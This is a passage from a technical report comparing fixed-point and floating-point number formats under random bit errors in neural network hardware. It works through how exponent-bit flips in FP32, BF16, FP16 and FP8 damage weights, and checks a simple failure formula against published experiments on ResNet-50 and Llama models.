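# Fixed-point and floating-point number formats under random bit errors in neural networks

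## Bit errors and the two ways of storing a number

Fixed point and floating point are the two standard ways to store a real number in a limited number of bits. A fixed-point number is an integer that the hardware interprets in units of some constant, such as 1/128. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, a power of two and some significant digits. Neural networks use both. Designers usually choose between them based on accuracy, speed and chip area, but the choice also affects how much harm an accidental bit change does. A single bit error can multiply a floating-point number by an enormous factor, but it can't push a fixed-point number outside the range of its format.

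A bit flip changes a stored or computed bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This report covers random flips. Attackers can also flip bits chosen to do the most damage, but that is a separate security problem.

### What a network stores and computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers learned in training, and adds up the products. Each output is a sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, usually passed through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are called activations.

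The hardware computes this sum one term at a time, using a multiply-accumulate unit that multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total in a register called the accumulator. *Rethinking Numerical Representations for Deep Neural Networks* (Hill, Zamirai and colleagues, 2018) describes this operation as the key building block of neural-network hardware. An accelerator chip contains thousands of these units side by side.

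The accumulator is wider than the weights and activations because the product of two 8-bit integers can need 16 bits, and a sum of many products needs more. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) note in *RangeGuard* that a widely used arrangement keeps weights and activations as 8-bit integers and sums their products in 32 bits. This leaves room for about 131,000 of the largest possible products. Narrow floating-point formats work the same way. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use 8-bit floating point only for storage and do the sums in 16 or 32 bits. An "8-bit network" therefore stores 8-bit numbers in memory and uses wider ones briefly during arithmetic.

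### Where the flips come from

High-energy particles are the classic cause of bit errors. A neutron or proton that strikes a chip can leave enough charge behind to change the value in a memory cell without damaging the cell. This is rare on the ground. The natural flux at sea level is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, according to *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), so the experimenters put their boards in a beam of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, counted the errors, and scaled the result down to the natural flux. The usual unit for error rates is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) assumed about 20 FIT per megabit of on-chip memory, extrapolated from measurements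 on an older manufacturing process. At that rate, a chip with 100 megabytes of on-chip memory has one error about every seven years, and a cluster of 10,000 chips has one about every six hours.

Radiation is harsher in orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put Google's Trillium TPU, an AI accelerator chip, in a proton beam while it ran a transformer model. Silent data corruption, a wrong output with no error signal, occurred about once per 14 to 20 rad of radiation dose. The memory attached to the chip had an uncorrectable error about once per 44 rad. A well-shielded satellite in the intended low orbit would receive roughly 150 rad a year. At one inference per second, about one inference in three million would be corrupted. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judge this rate probably acceptable for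 running a model but leave open whether it is acceptable for training one.

Lowering the supply voltage causes far more flips, but engineers do it to save energy. SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, has a minimum voltage for error-free operation. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the error rate climbs exponentially below that voltage, because small manufacturing differences make some cells fail before others. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements in which the rate can exceed 10% of all bits at 76% of that minimum voltage. That is an extreme operating point, and Stutz and colleagues use 1% as their example of a rate worth tolerating.

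The main memory of large GPUs is another source of errors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies joined by vertical wires, and the stacking adds heat, mechanical stress and more ways to fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of unexpected interruptions in a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. HBM was the most common, with 155 interruptions, or 22.9% of the total.

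Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that GPU memory in a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, measured by mean time between errors. Their logs omit single-bit errors because the memory's error-correcting code (extra check bits that let the hardware repair small errors) fixes them without a log entry. Both sets of figures count only errors that get past error protection, so raw bit flips are more frequent.

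### The bit error rate and the independent-flip model

The bit error rate, p, is the probability that any given bit flips. Most analyses also assume that bits flip independently of each other. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) state this model in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. Most simulated fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose to measure the effect on a network's output, uses the same model.

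Under this model the expected number of flips is p times the number of bits. A network with a billion weights at p = 10⁻⁹ suffers on average 32 flips if each weight takes 32 bits, and 8 flips if each takes 8 bits. The narrower format presents a smaller target before any question of how much damage a flip does. For a single number of B bits, the probability of at least one flip is

    1 − (1 − p)^B  ≈  B × p   (when B × p is small)

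which at p = 0.001 gives 0.8% for an 8-bit number and about 3% for a 32-bit one.

Some experiments give the error rate per number instead of per bit, and the two are easy to confuse. In one protocol, Mubarik and colleagues flip a single random bit in each 16- or 32-bit word with a chosen probability. If 1% of 16-bit words each have one flipped bit, the bit error rate is about 0.06%. Their harshest tests isolate the effect of a bit position by flipping it in every word of the targeted data, a pattern that doesn't correspond to any natural fault.

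Realistic values of p span many orders of magnitude. The radiation figure that Li and colleagues use comes to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit for each hour of exposure, while SRAM at a very low voltage reaches 10⁻² or 10⁻¹. A result at p = 1% is therefore directly relevant to low-voltage chips but has almost no bearing on a server at sea level, where it is more useful to know what a single flip does.

The independent-flip model ignores the fact that flips in stacked memory often come in clusters. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) lists short bursts within a few bytes, defects along whole rows or columns, and faults in the vertical wires. Ko and colleagues explain how one such burst occurs. In HBM3, the generation of stacked memory in many current GPUs, a small driver circuit typically serves 32 data bits per access. A single defective driver can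 corrupt all 32, which is the size of one FP32 weight, two 16-bit weights or four 8-bit weights. The correcting code inside the memory can repair only 16 bits, so the error reaches the processor.

Error correction makes the remaining errors more likely to be clustered, because it removes isolated flips but lets larger bursts through. The independent model should therefore fit unprotected SRAM better than it fits the protected main memory of a GPU. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case of silent corruption at Meta to 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, that had jumped by more than 10⁷, a pattern that independent flips would almost never produce.

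Bits are not all equally likely to flip. When the voltage of the arithmetic circuits drops, the logic slows down, and an addition may not finish before the chip reads the result. *CREATE* (2026) models an array of 8-bit multipliers with 24-bit accumulators and finds frequent large errors in the high bits, which have to wait for carries from all the bits below them. The highest bits also affect the value most, so assuming a uniform p understates the harm from such faults. In memory, flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0 may differ in frequency, and Stutz and colleagues show a measured chip whose errors line up along columns.

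Bacellar and colleagues call the model a first-order abstraction and warn against reading their formulas as exact predictions for strongly correlated faults. They maintain that the broad advantages of low precision remain as long as the faults are local and bounded. This seems fair for comparing number formats, because a burst changes how often values go wrong and how many go wrong together, but not the largest value a format can hold.

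### Flips that stay and flips that pass

How long an error lasts depends on where it happens. A flip in a stored weight stays until something rewrites the weight, and every inference in the meantime uses the wrong value. In a convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across an image, a single inference uses the same wrong weight many times. A flip in a multiplier or an accumulator corrupts only one sum. Li and colleagues separate the two cases in their experiments because the hardware reads a faulty value in the arithmetic path only once, but may read a faulty value in a buffer repeatedly and spread the error to several places. Activations fall in between because they stay in memory only briefly, but several later sums may use them before the chip overwrites them.

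A stuck cell is worse than a flipped weight because it holds one value whatever the chip writes to it, so reloading the network repairs only the flipped weight. Low-voltage errors persist in much the same way. In the model of Stutz and colleagues, the faulty positions are specific to each memory array and differ between chips, and a cell that fails at one voltage also fails at every lower voltage. Modern GPUs can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, but this does not always work. Cui and colleagues found one memory error that persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset.

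Studies consider different faults, so the results of one do not always apply to another. *CREATE* assumes that error correction protects memory and injects faults only into the arithmetic, while Stutz and colleagues focus on stored weights and treat activations and inputs as an additional case.

### Fixed point

A fixed-point format Qm.n has a sign bit, m integer bits and n fractional bits, so each number takes m + n + 1 bits. The hardware reads them as a two's-complement integer, which is an ordinary binary integer except that its top bit counts as a negative amount. The value is that integer times the constant 2⁻ⁿ:

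    value = 2^-n × ( −b[m+n]·2^(m+n) + b[m+n−1]·2^(m+n−1) + … + b[1]·2 + b[0] )

Here b[m+n] is the sign bit and b[0] is the lowest bit. The stored bits do not record n. Hill and colleagues write that fixed-point arithmetic is computationally identical to integer arithmetic and differs only in how each bit position is interpreted.

The step of a fixed-point format, Δ = 2⁻ⁿ, is the constant gap between neighbouring values. The range, R, is the distance from the smallest value, −2^m, to the largest, 2^m − 2⁻ⁿ. In Q0.7, an 8-bit format with no integer bits, the step is 1/128 and the values run from −1 to 127/128. When a result falls outside the range, the hardware usually saturates it, replacing it with the nearest value the format can hold.

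For a given number of bits, a wider range means a coarser step. Li and colleagues tested two 32-bit fixed-point formats, Q5.26 and Q21.10. Q5.26 covers about ±32 in steps of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and Q21.10 covers about ±2 million in steps of roughly 0.001. The two formats behaved very differently when bits flipped.

The convention above, which Texas Instruments introduced, does not count the sign bit in m. Arm's convention does, so the same 8-bit format is Q0.7 in the first convention and Q1.7 in the second. Li and colleagues use their own notation, in which 16b_rb10 means Q5.10.

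### Floating point

A floating-point format divides its bits among a sign s, an exponent e and a mantissa. The exponent is an unsigned integer, from which the hardware subtracts a constant, the bias, so that it can express both large and small powers of two. The mantissa holds the binary digits after an implied leading 1. For ordinary values,

    value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.mantissa

In floating-point formats, the step between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. In FP32, the step is about 10⁻⁷ between 1 and 2 and about 10²³ between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹, but it stays roughly the same in proportion to the value. The exponent bits determine how large and how small a number can be, and the mantissa bits determine how precise it is.

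| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Bias | Largest finite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 127 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 65,504 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 57,344 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 448 |

FP32 was long the default for neural networks. BF16 is FP32 with most of the mantissa cut off, so it has the same range in half the bits. FP16 has a smaller range but more precision than BF16. The 8-bit formats are named for their layout, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the corrections computed during training.

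Some bit patterns do not follow the formula. An exponent of all zeros marks zero and the smallest numbers, and an exponent of all ones usually marks infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). But E4M3 has no infinity and reserves only one pattern for NaN, ignoring the sign. The rest of the top exponent is used for ordinary numbers, which raises the largest value from 240 to 448. Implementations differ in how they handle values that are too large. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of such formats, an input of 1,000 becomes 448 in one E4M3 implementation and NaN in another, and the standard permits both.

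In all five formats, the bias is just under half of the exponent's range, so the most significant exponent bit is 0 for every value of magnitude below 2. Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than that, so in a typical network nearly every weight has a 0 in the bit that most affects its magnitude.

### Scaled integers

Strict Q-formats are no longer the usual form of fixed point in neural networks. Most current "fixed-point" networks use INT8 or INT4, 8-bit or 4-bit integers, together with a scale factor that turns them back into real values:

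    real value ≈ scale factor × stored integer

An INT8 value runs from −128 to 127 and an INT4 value from −8 to 7. All the numbers in a group, such as the weights in a layer, share one scale factor. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) gives a common way to choose it. If the values in a layer lie between −bound and +bound, the stored integer for a value x is 128·x/bound, rounded down, so the scale factor is bound/128.

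A Q-format is a scaled integer whose scale factor is a power of two. A bound of 1 gives a scale factor of 1/128, which is exactly Q0.7, and a bound of 2 gives 1/64, which is Q1.6. A bound of 0.3 gives a scale factor of about 0.00234, which is not a power of two and so matches no Q-format, but the representable values are still evenly spaced, with a hard limit at each end. Allowing other scale factors lets the range fit the data closely, so fewer of the 256 available values go unused.

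Some schemes also shift the values. *MCEL* (2026) describes uniform quantisation in which the hardware subtracts the smallest value in the group before scaling, so that the n-bit integers 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 cover the range from the smallest value to the largest. For weights between −0.2 and 0.3 in 8 bits, the step is 0.5/255 and 0.1 becomes 153. The shift helps when the values are not symmetric around zero, as after ReLU.

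The scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and it must also be stored in memory. An INT8 network therefore still contains a few floating-point values, each of which affects every integer in its group.

### The number 0.1 in both formats

FP32 represents a weight of 0.1, an ordinary size in a neural network, as a power of two times a number between 1 and 2, which gives 2⁻⁴ × 1.6. The exponent field holds −4 + 127 = 123, or 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 2 + 1 as a sum of powers of two. The fraction 0.6 has no finite binary expansion, so the mantissa holds the nearest 23-bit approximation.

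| Part of the FP32 number | Stored bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 01111011 | 123, so the power is 2⁻⁴ |
| Mantissa | 10011001100110011001101 | 1.60000002… |

The stored value is 0.1000000015. The exponent starts with a 0, as it must for a number below 2, followed by four 1s.

In Q0.7 the stored integer is 0.1 × 128 = 12.8, which rounds to 13, or 8 + 4 + 1. (Rounding down, as in the INT8 formula above, would give 12.) Each bit has a fixed worth:

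| Place value | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The stored value is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/128 = 0.1015625. The rounding error is about 1.6% of the weight, roughly a million times the error in FP32.

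## What a flipped bit does to a floating-point value

The effect of a bit flip depends on which part of the number the bit belongs to. When 0.1 is stored in FP32, 30 of the 32 possible single-bit flips leave the magnitude below 0.12, one gives 1.6, and one gives 3.4 × 10³⁷.

### Sign, mantissa and exponent

Ko and colleagues work out the effect of flipping each bit of a BF16 value. The same reasoning applies to every format that uses the formula (−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × 1.mantissa.

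A flip of the sign bit turns x into −x, so the error is 2|x|.

The mantissa bits encode a number between 1 and 2, and the k-th bit from the left is worth 2⁻ᵏ. Flipping that bit changes x by 2^(e − bias) × 2⁻ᵏ. Since |x| is at least 2^(e − bias), the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ|x|, which is |x|/2 for the top mantissa bit and less for the others. Even if every mantissa bit flips, the error stays below |x|, because the mantissa still encodes a number between 1 and 2.

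The exponent bits behave differently because they set the power of two that scales the value x. If they are numbered from j = 0 for the least significant, flipping bit j adds 2^j to the exponent or subtracts it, which multiplies x by 2^(2^j) or 2^(−2^j). Each step up in j squares the factor. For the eight exponent bits of FP32 and BF16, the factors 2^(2^j) are 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 × 10⁹, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

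Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 moves x towards zero. The error is always less than |x|, so at worst the weight effectively disappears, which does less harm than a sign flip. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 increases |x|, and only the format's largest value limits the result.

Both effects show up in the FP32 encoding of 0.1, whose exponent bits are 01111011:

| Flipped bit | Change | New value |
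|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.1 |
| Exponent bit 7 (top) | 0 to 1 | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent bit 6 | 1 to 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit 5 | 1 to 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent bit 4 | 1 to 0 | 0.0000015 |
| Exponent bit 3 | 1 to 0 | 0.00039 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 0 to 1 | 1.6 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 1 to 0 | 0.025 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 1 to 0 | 0.05 |
| Top mantissa bit | 1 to 0 | 0.069 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 1 to 0 | 0.099999994 |

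### The top exponent bit

Any number of magnitude below 2, not just 0.1, has a 0 in its top exponent bit. Flipping any other bit leaves that 0 in place, so the result is still below 2 in magnitude. Every weight of magnitude below 2 therefore has exactly one bit, the top exponent bit, whose flip can raise its magnitude to 2 or more and do great damage.

Elliott, Hoemmen and Mueller (2013), in *Exploiting Data Representation for Fault Tolerance*, studied 64-bit floating-point dot products in scientific computing. They showed that when all the numbers are smaller than 1, a single bit flip causes an error that is either below 1 or very large.

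Almost all trained weights meet this condition. Hassan and Rehman (2026), in *UniCASE*, examined three image classifiers and found that the weights had a roughly bell-shaped distribution around zero. When they averaged the value of each bit position over all the weights, the top exponent bits hardly varied.

The damage from the top bit depends on how many exponent bits the format has. Each format rounds 0.1 slightly differently, and the flip then multiplies the rounded value:

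| Format | Stored value for 0.1 | Factor | After a top-exponent flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.1000000015 | 2¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| BF16 | 0.1001 | 2¹²⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | 0.09998 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 6,552 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 0.09375 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 6,144 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 0.1016 | 2⁸ = 256 | 26 |

The size of the original weight matters more in formats with fewer exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.001 into about 66 in FP16, which a network might survive. In FP32, the same flip turns it into 3.4 × 10³⁵, which is no better than the 3.4 × 10³⁷ that results from a weight of 0.1.

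Zero and values of 2 or more behave differently. Zero has an exponent field of all zeros, so it does not follow the multiplication rule, and flipping its top exponent bit gives exactly 2 in all five formats. This matters for activations because ReLU produces many zeros. In values of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the number to almost nothing. For these values, the large increases come from flips in the lower exponent bits. FP32 stores 4 with the exponent bits 10000001, and flipping any of the six zeros multiplies the value by between 4 and 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Few weights are as large as 2, but activations more often are.

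A memory whose bits flipped only from 1 to 0 would therefore do little harm to floating-point weights. The top exponent bit is so important because of the usual assumption that flips in both directions are equally likely.

### Infinities and NaNs

A number that is at least 1 and less than 2 has an exponent field of 0 followed by all ones. Flipping the top exponent bit makes the field all ones, which in FP32, BF16, FP16 and E5M2 means infinity or NaN. The number 1 becomes infinity, because its mantissa bits are all zero, and 1.5 becomes NaN. E4M3 uses most bit patterns with that exponent for ordinary numbers, so 1 becomes 256, 1.75 becomes 448, and only 1.875 becomes NaN.

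NaN spreads through a network more reliably than a very large number does. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is itself NaN, even a product with zero, whereas a weight of 10³⁷ has no effect when its input is zero. One NaN weight turns every output that uses it into NaN, and after another layer or so, usually all the values are NaN.

Very large values can also become infinities and NaNs a few steps later. In FP16, multiplying the corrupted weight 6,552 by an input of 11 gives a product above the format's maximum of 65,504, so the result becomes infinity. Adding infinity to minus infinity, or multiplying infinity by zero, then gives NaN.

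A NaN is at least easy to detect. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during language model training, describes the standard safeguard, which is to skip an update when the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is NaN or infinite. In its experiments, this check prevented many crashes and greatly narrowed the spread of outcomes, but some runs still produced badly degraded models. The check does not detect corrupted values that stay finite.

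### The expected error and its limits

Bacellar and colleagues derive the expected squared error of a neuron's output, y = Σ wᵢxᵢ, when each bit of its floating-point weights flips independently with probability p. Write wᵢ′ for a corrupted weight, Γᵢ for its mean and Ωᵢ for the mean of its square. Their theorem is

    E[(y′ − y)²]  =  Σ xᵢ² (Ωᵢ − Γᵢ²)  +  ( Σ xᵢ (Γᵢ − wᵢ) )²

The Ωᵢ − Γᵢ² part measures the spread of the corrupted output, and the Γᵢ − wᵢ part measures how far its average is from the correct output.

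Because the bits flip independently, Ωᵢ is a product of separate contributions from the sign, the mantissa and the exponent. The sign contributes exactly 1, and the mantissa contribution stays small whatever happens. The exponent contributes

    2^(2(e − bias))  ×  the product over all exponent bits j of  [ (1 − p) + p × 2^(±2 × 2^j) ]

with a plus where the stored bit is 0 and a minus where it is 1. For the top exponent bit of 0.1 in FP32, the last term in the bracket is p × 2²⁵⁶, so Ω comes to roughly p × 10⁷⁵.

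With p = 10⁻⁹, the expected squared error of this one weight is about 10⁶⁶. With p = 10⁻³⁰, a rate too low for anyone to ever see a flip, it is still about 10⁴⁵. The actual error is almost always zero in both cases, but the rare errors are so large that the mean is enormous at any error rate worth considering. The theorem is still useful for ranking formats, where it places floating point far below integers, but it can't be used to predict the error rate at which a network stops working. Its averages also leave out infinities and NaNs, which have no finite square.

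The probability that a top exponent bit flips at all is a better guide.

### Counting the dangerous bits

Take a network with N weights, nearly all of magnitude below 2. It has about N dangerous bits, one per weight. The chance that none of them flips is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np), so

    P(at least one top-exponent flip)  ≈  1 − e^(−Np)

This probability reaches one half when Np is about 0.7. It does not depend on the number of bits per weight, so an FP32 network and a BF16 network with the same number of weights face the same risk at a given bit error rate.

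Treating this as the chance that the network fails assumes that a single such flip is enough to ruin it and that all other flips are harmless. Both assumptions should be roughly right in FP32 and BF16, though neither is exactly true. If weight wᵢ changes to wᵢ′, the neuron's output changes by xᵢ(wᵢ′ − wᵢ), and with wᵢ′ around 10³⁷ that one term is far larger than thousands of ordinary ones combined. ReLU sets the output to zero if the huge term is negative and passes it on in full if it is positive. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also normalise their activations by dividing each vector by its overall size, so a single enormous entry leaves all the others close to zero.

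Ko and colleagues tested this as groundwork for an error-correction scheme. They flipped random bits in both the weights and activations of three unprotected BF16 models: the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language models Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 100 trials for each model and error rate. The language models answered four-way multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%.

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters. Ko and colleagues give about 1 billion for Llama-3.2-1B, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) gives 8.03 billion for Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages below come from the formula and these counts, not from Ko and colleagues.

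| Model | Bit error rate | Chance of a top-exponent flip in the weights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.5% | accuracy essentially unchanged |
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁸ | 23% | most runs fairly accurate, some near zero |
| ResNet-50 | 10⁻⁷ | 92% | most runs near zero |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% | some runs collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻⁹ | 63% | most runs collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% | noticeable loss of accuracy |
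| Llama-3.1-8B | 10⁻⁹ | over 99.9% | every run at chance |

The formula fits surprisingly well for one with no adjustable parameters. It also explains why runs at the same error rate ended so differently, because some had a flip in the top exponent bit and others did not. Ko and colleagues later repeated the test with a realistic mix of memory faults, mostly bursts within 16 or 32 neighbouring bits, and the unprotected models failed at about the same rates.

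The fit is partly luck, however, because the formula ignores the activations. In another of their tests, they flipped only the top exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹, about 1 trial in 100 should have had a flip in the weights, but 10 in 100 collapsed. At 10⁻¹², the formula gives 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100 collapsed. The likely reason is the 156 billion activations that Ko and colleagues count alongside the roughly 1 billion weights. If every activation flip had caused a collapse, about 79 of the 100 trials at 10⁻¹¹ would have collapsed. Most flipped activations therefore did no lasting harm, but together they probably caused most of the failures. When activations are exposed too, an estimate based only on the weights is closer to a lower limit on the risk.

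Other bits matter at higher error rates. In Llama-3.2-1B, flips in lower exponent bits caused severe losses at error rates around 10⁻⁸, while sign and mantissa flips had little effect until 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, about 10,000 of the model's weights have the wrong sign.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits only in the weights of language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which avoids the complication of errors in the activations. In a programming test, the failed answers were mostly readable code with faulty logic at error rates up to 10⁻⁹, and were all strings of garbage above that rate. For models of these sizes, the formula reaches one half at rates between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the switch to garbage came at a somewhat higher error rate than it predicts.

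Wen and colleagues also found that the table of word embeddings, which turns each input word into a vector, tolerated much higher error rates than the rest of the model. They suggest this is because the model uses the table only once, at the start. Another, simpler reason is that the model reads only the rows for words in the prompt, so most flips in the table land in rows it doesn't read. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its sub-networks for each input. It lost less accuracy from a flipped weight than a comparable dense model, because only 20–30% of the experts were active. N should therefore be the number of weights that the computation reads.

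### Are language models more fragile, or just larger?

Ko and colleagues report that the language models failed at error rates two to three orders of magnitude lower than ResNet-50 did. They suggest the transformer architecture is responsible, because attention can spread a corrupted value to many words and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, can carry it through the network.

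Size alone predicts almost the same gap. Llama-3.1-8B has about 310 times as many weights as ResNet-50, so it should fail at an error rate about 310 times lower, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.2-1B the ratio is about 40. That leaves very little of the gap for architecture to explain in these experiments. The mechanisms Ko and colleagues describe may well be real, since something has to turn one bad value into a wrong answer, but a similarly large convolutional network would presumably have failed at similar error rates. To show an effect of architecture, an experiment would have to compare the two kinds of network with the same number of flips.

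Two studies measured how a single fault affects a language model. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran more than 13 million trials with one fault per inference, either one or two flipped bits in a computed value or two flipped bits in a weight. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per inference in FP16 models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, and the largest drop in performance was about 5%.

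Those averages are small, but flipping one particular bit causes a large loss. Huang and colleagues tested each bit position separately on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, flipping one bit of an activation while the model read the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.0% without faults. Flipping the top exponent bit lowered the score to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80.5% or higher. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit alone should lower the score by an average of 21.2/16, or 1.3 points. This matches the average loss Huang and colleagues measured when they chose the bit at random.

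An FP16 language model usually survives a random flip, and most of its average loss comes from the one flip in sixteen that often breaks it. The per-inference averages and the collapses that Ko and colleagues saw are compatible, because a test at a fixed bit error rate exposes billions of dangerous bits to errors at once, while a test with one random flip has only a small chance of hitting one.

Huang and colleagues found that, among the floating-point formats, FP16 recovers best from bit flips, followed by FP32 and then BF16. They attribute BF16's result to its larger exponent field, which explains why it does worse than FP16 but not why it does worse than FP32, whose exponent field is the same size. With one flip per trial, BF16 does worse than FP32 because a random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16 in BF16 and one time in 32 in FP32. At a fixed bit error rate, the two should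 be about equally vulnerable.

### Wider networks

Bacellar and colleagues trained small FP32 networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 1,024 neurons and flipped bits at a range of error rates. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the widest network lost nearly 40% of its accuracy at an error rate of p = 10⁻⁵, while the narrowest lost little.

They attribute this to weight errors not averaging to zero. When a neuron sums n inputs, the errors add in the same direction, so the part of the squared error due to their nonzero mean grows as n². They call this bias accumulation.

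Their own theorem makes this unlikely at such a low error rate. In FP32, top-exponent flips dominate both parts of the formula. If aᵢ = wᵢxᵢ is the correct value of each product, the scatter is about p × 2²⁵⁶ × Σaᵢ² and the drift is about p² × 2²⁵⁶ × (Σaᵢ)². The ratio of drift to scatter is p(Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ², which is at most pn. With p = 10⁻⁵ and n at most 1,024, the drift is at most about 1% of the scatter. Besides, each hidden neuron has 784 inputs, one per pixel, no matter how many hidden neurons there are.

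The number of weights is a simpler explanation. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the narrowest network has about 51,000 weights and the widest about 814,000. At p = 10⁻⁵, an average of 0.5 top exponent bits flip in the narrowest network and 8 in the widest.

Not all of these flips ruin the network. Most of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and if the network receives them as zeros, a corrupted weight attached to a black pixel has no effect on that image. ReLU also blocks the negative errors, which are about half of the rest. If about a fifth of the pixels are not black, roughly one flip in ten affects any given image. An average of eight flips would then spoil about half the images, and an average of half a flip would spoil about 5%. This rough estimate is close to what Bacellar and colleagues measured.

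The same objection applies to their finding that deeper networks are more fragile, since each added layer also adds weights. Bias accumulation could still matter at much higher error rates, where many weights in the same sum are wrong at once. Width is still a disadvantage when choosing a network, whichever explanation is right.

### Severity follows the range of the format, mostly

The tests so far flipped bits in software. In *Not All Faults Are Equal*, a study aimed at satellite computers, Cai, Kiamarzi and colleagues (2026) simulated the hardware itself, an open-source RISC-V vector processor called Spatz. While the simulated chip multiplied matrices, they flipped one bit in a number entering a floating-point unit, at a random moment. In every format, they ran 1,000 trials each for the sign, exponent and mantissa, and measured how many outputs changed and by how much.

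Formats with a wider range mostly had larger errors. FP32 and BF16, which have the widest range, had the largest errors, and the two worst cases were exponent flips in those formats. FP16 had much smaller errors, and FP8 had the smallest. This pattern is consistent with the factors of 2¹²⁸ and 2¹⁶.

Range can't fully explain these results, though. The FP8 format in this study, E5M2, has the same five exponent bits as FP16 and almost the same largest value, yet it produced at most a tenth as many corrupted results. One possible reason is its two-bit mantissa, which is so coarse that many small errors disappear when the hardware rounds the sum.

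When the processor multiplied FP16 numbers but accumulated the products in FP32, fewer outputs were wrong and the errors were smaller. Accumulating FP8 products in 16 bits helped much less.

The ranking can change when the fault is not a single random flip. *LLM-PRISM* found FP8 the most resilient format for training with permanent hardware faults, followed by BF16 and then FP16, although BF16 has by far the widest range of the three. A permanent fault corrupts the same operation repeatedly. FP16 training already runs near the edges of its range, so software has to rescale the loss to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. A format with little spare range may tolerate repeated errors less well, even though each error is smaller.

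## What a flipped bit does to a fixed-point value

In a given fixed-point format, flipping a bit changes the value by an amount that depends only on the bit's position. A Qm.n number is a count of steps of size Δ = 2⁻ⁿ, and bit k, counting from 0 at the right, stands for 2^k steps. Flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the value by 2^(k−n), and flipping it from 1 to 0 lowers the value by the same amount. The sign bit contributes −2^m to the value, so flipping it from 0 to 1 lowers the value and flipping it from 1 to 0 raises it. Flipping the same bit therefore moves a weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.001 equally far.

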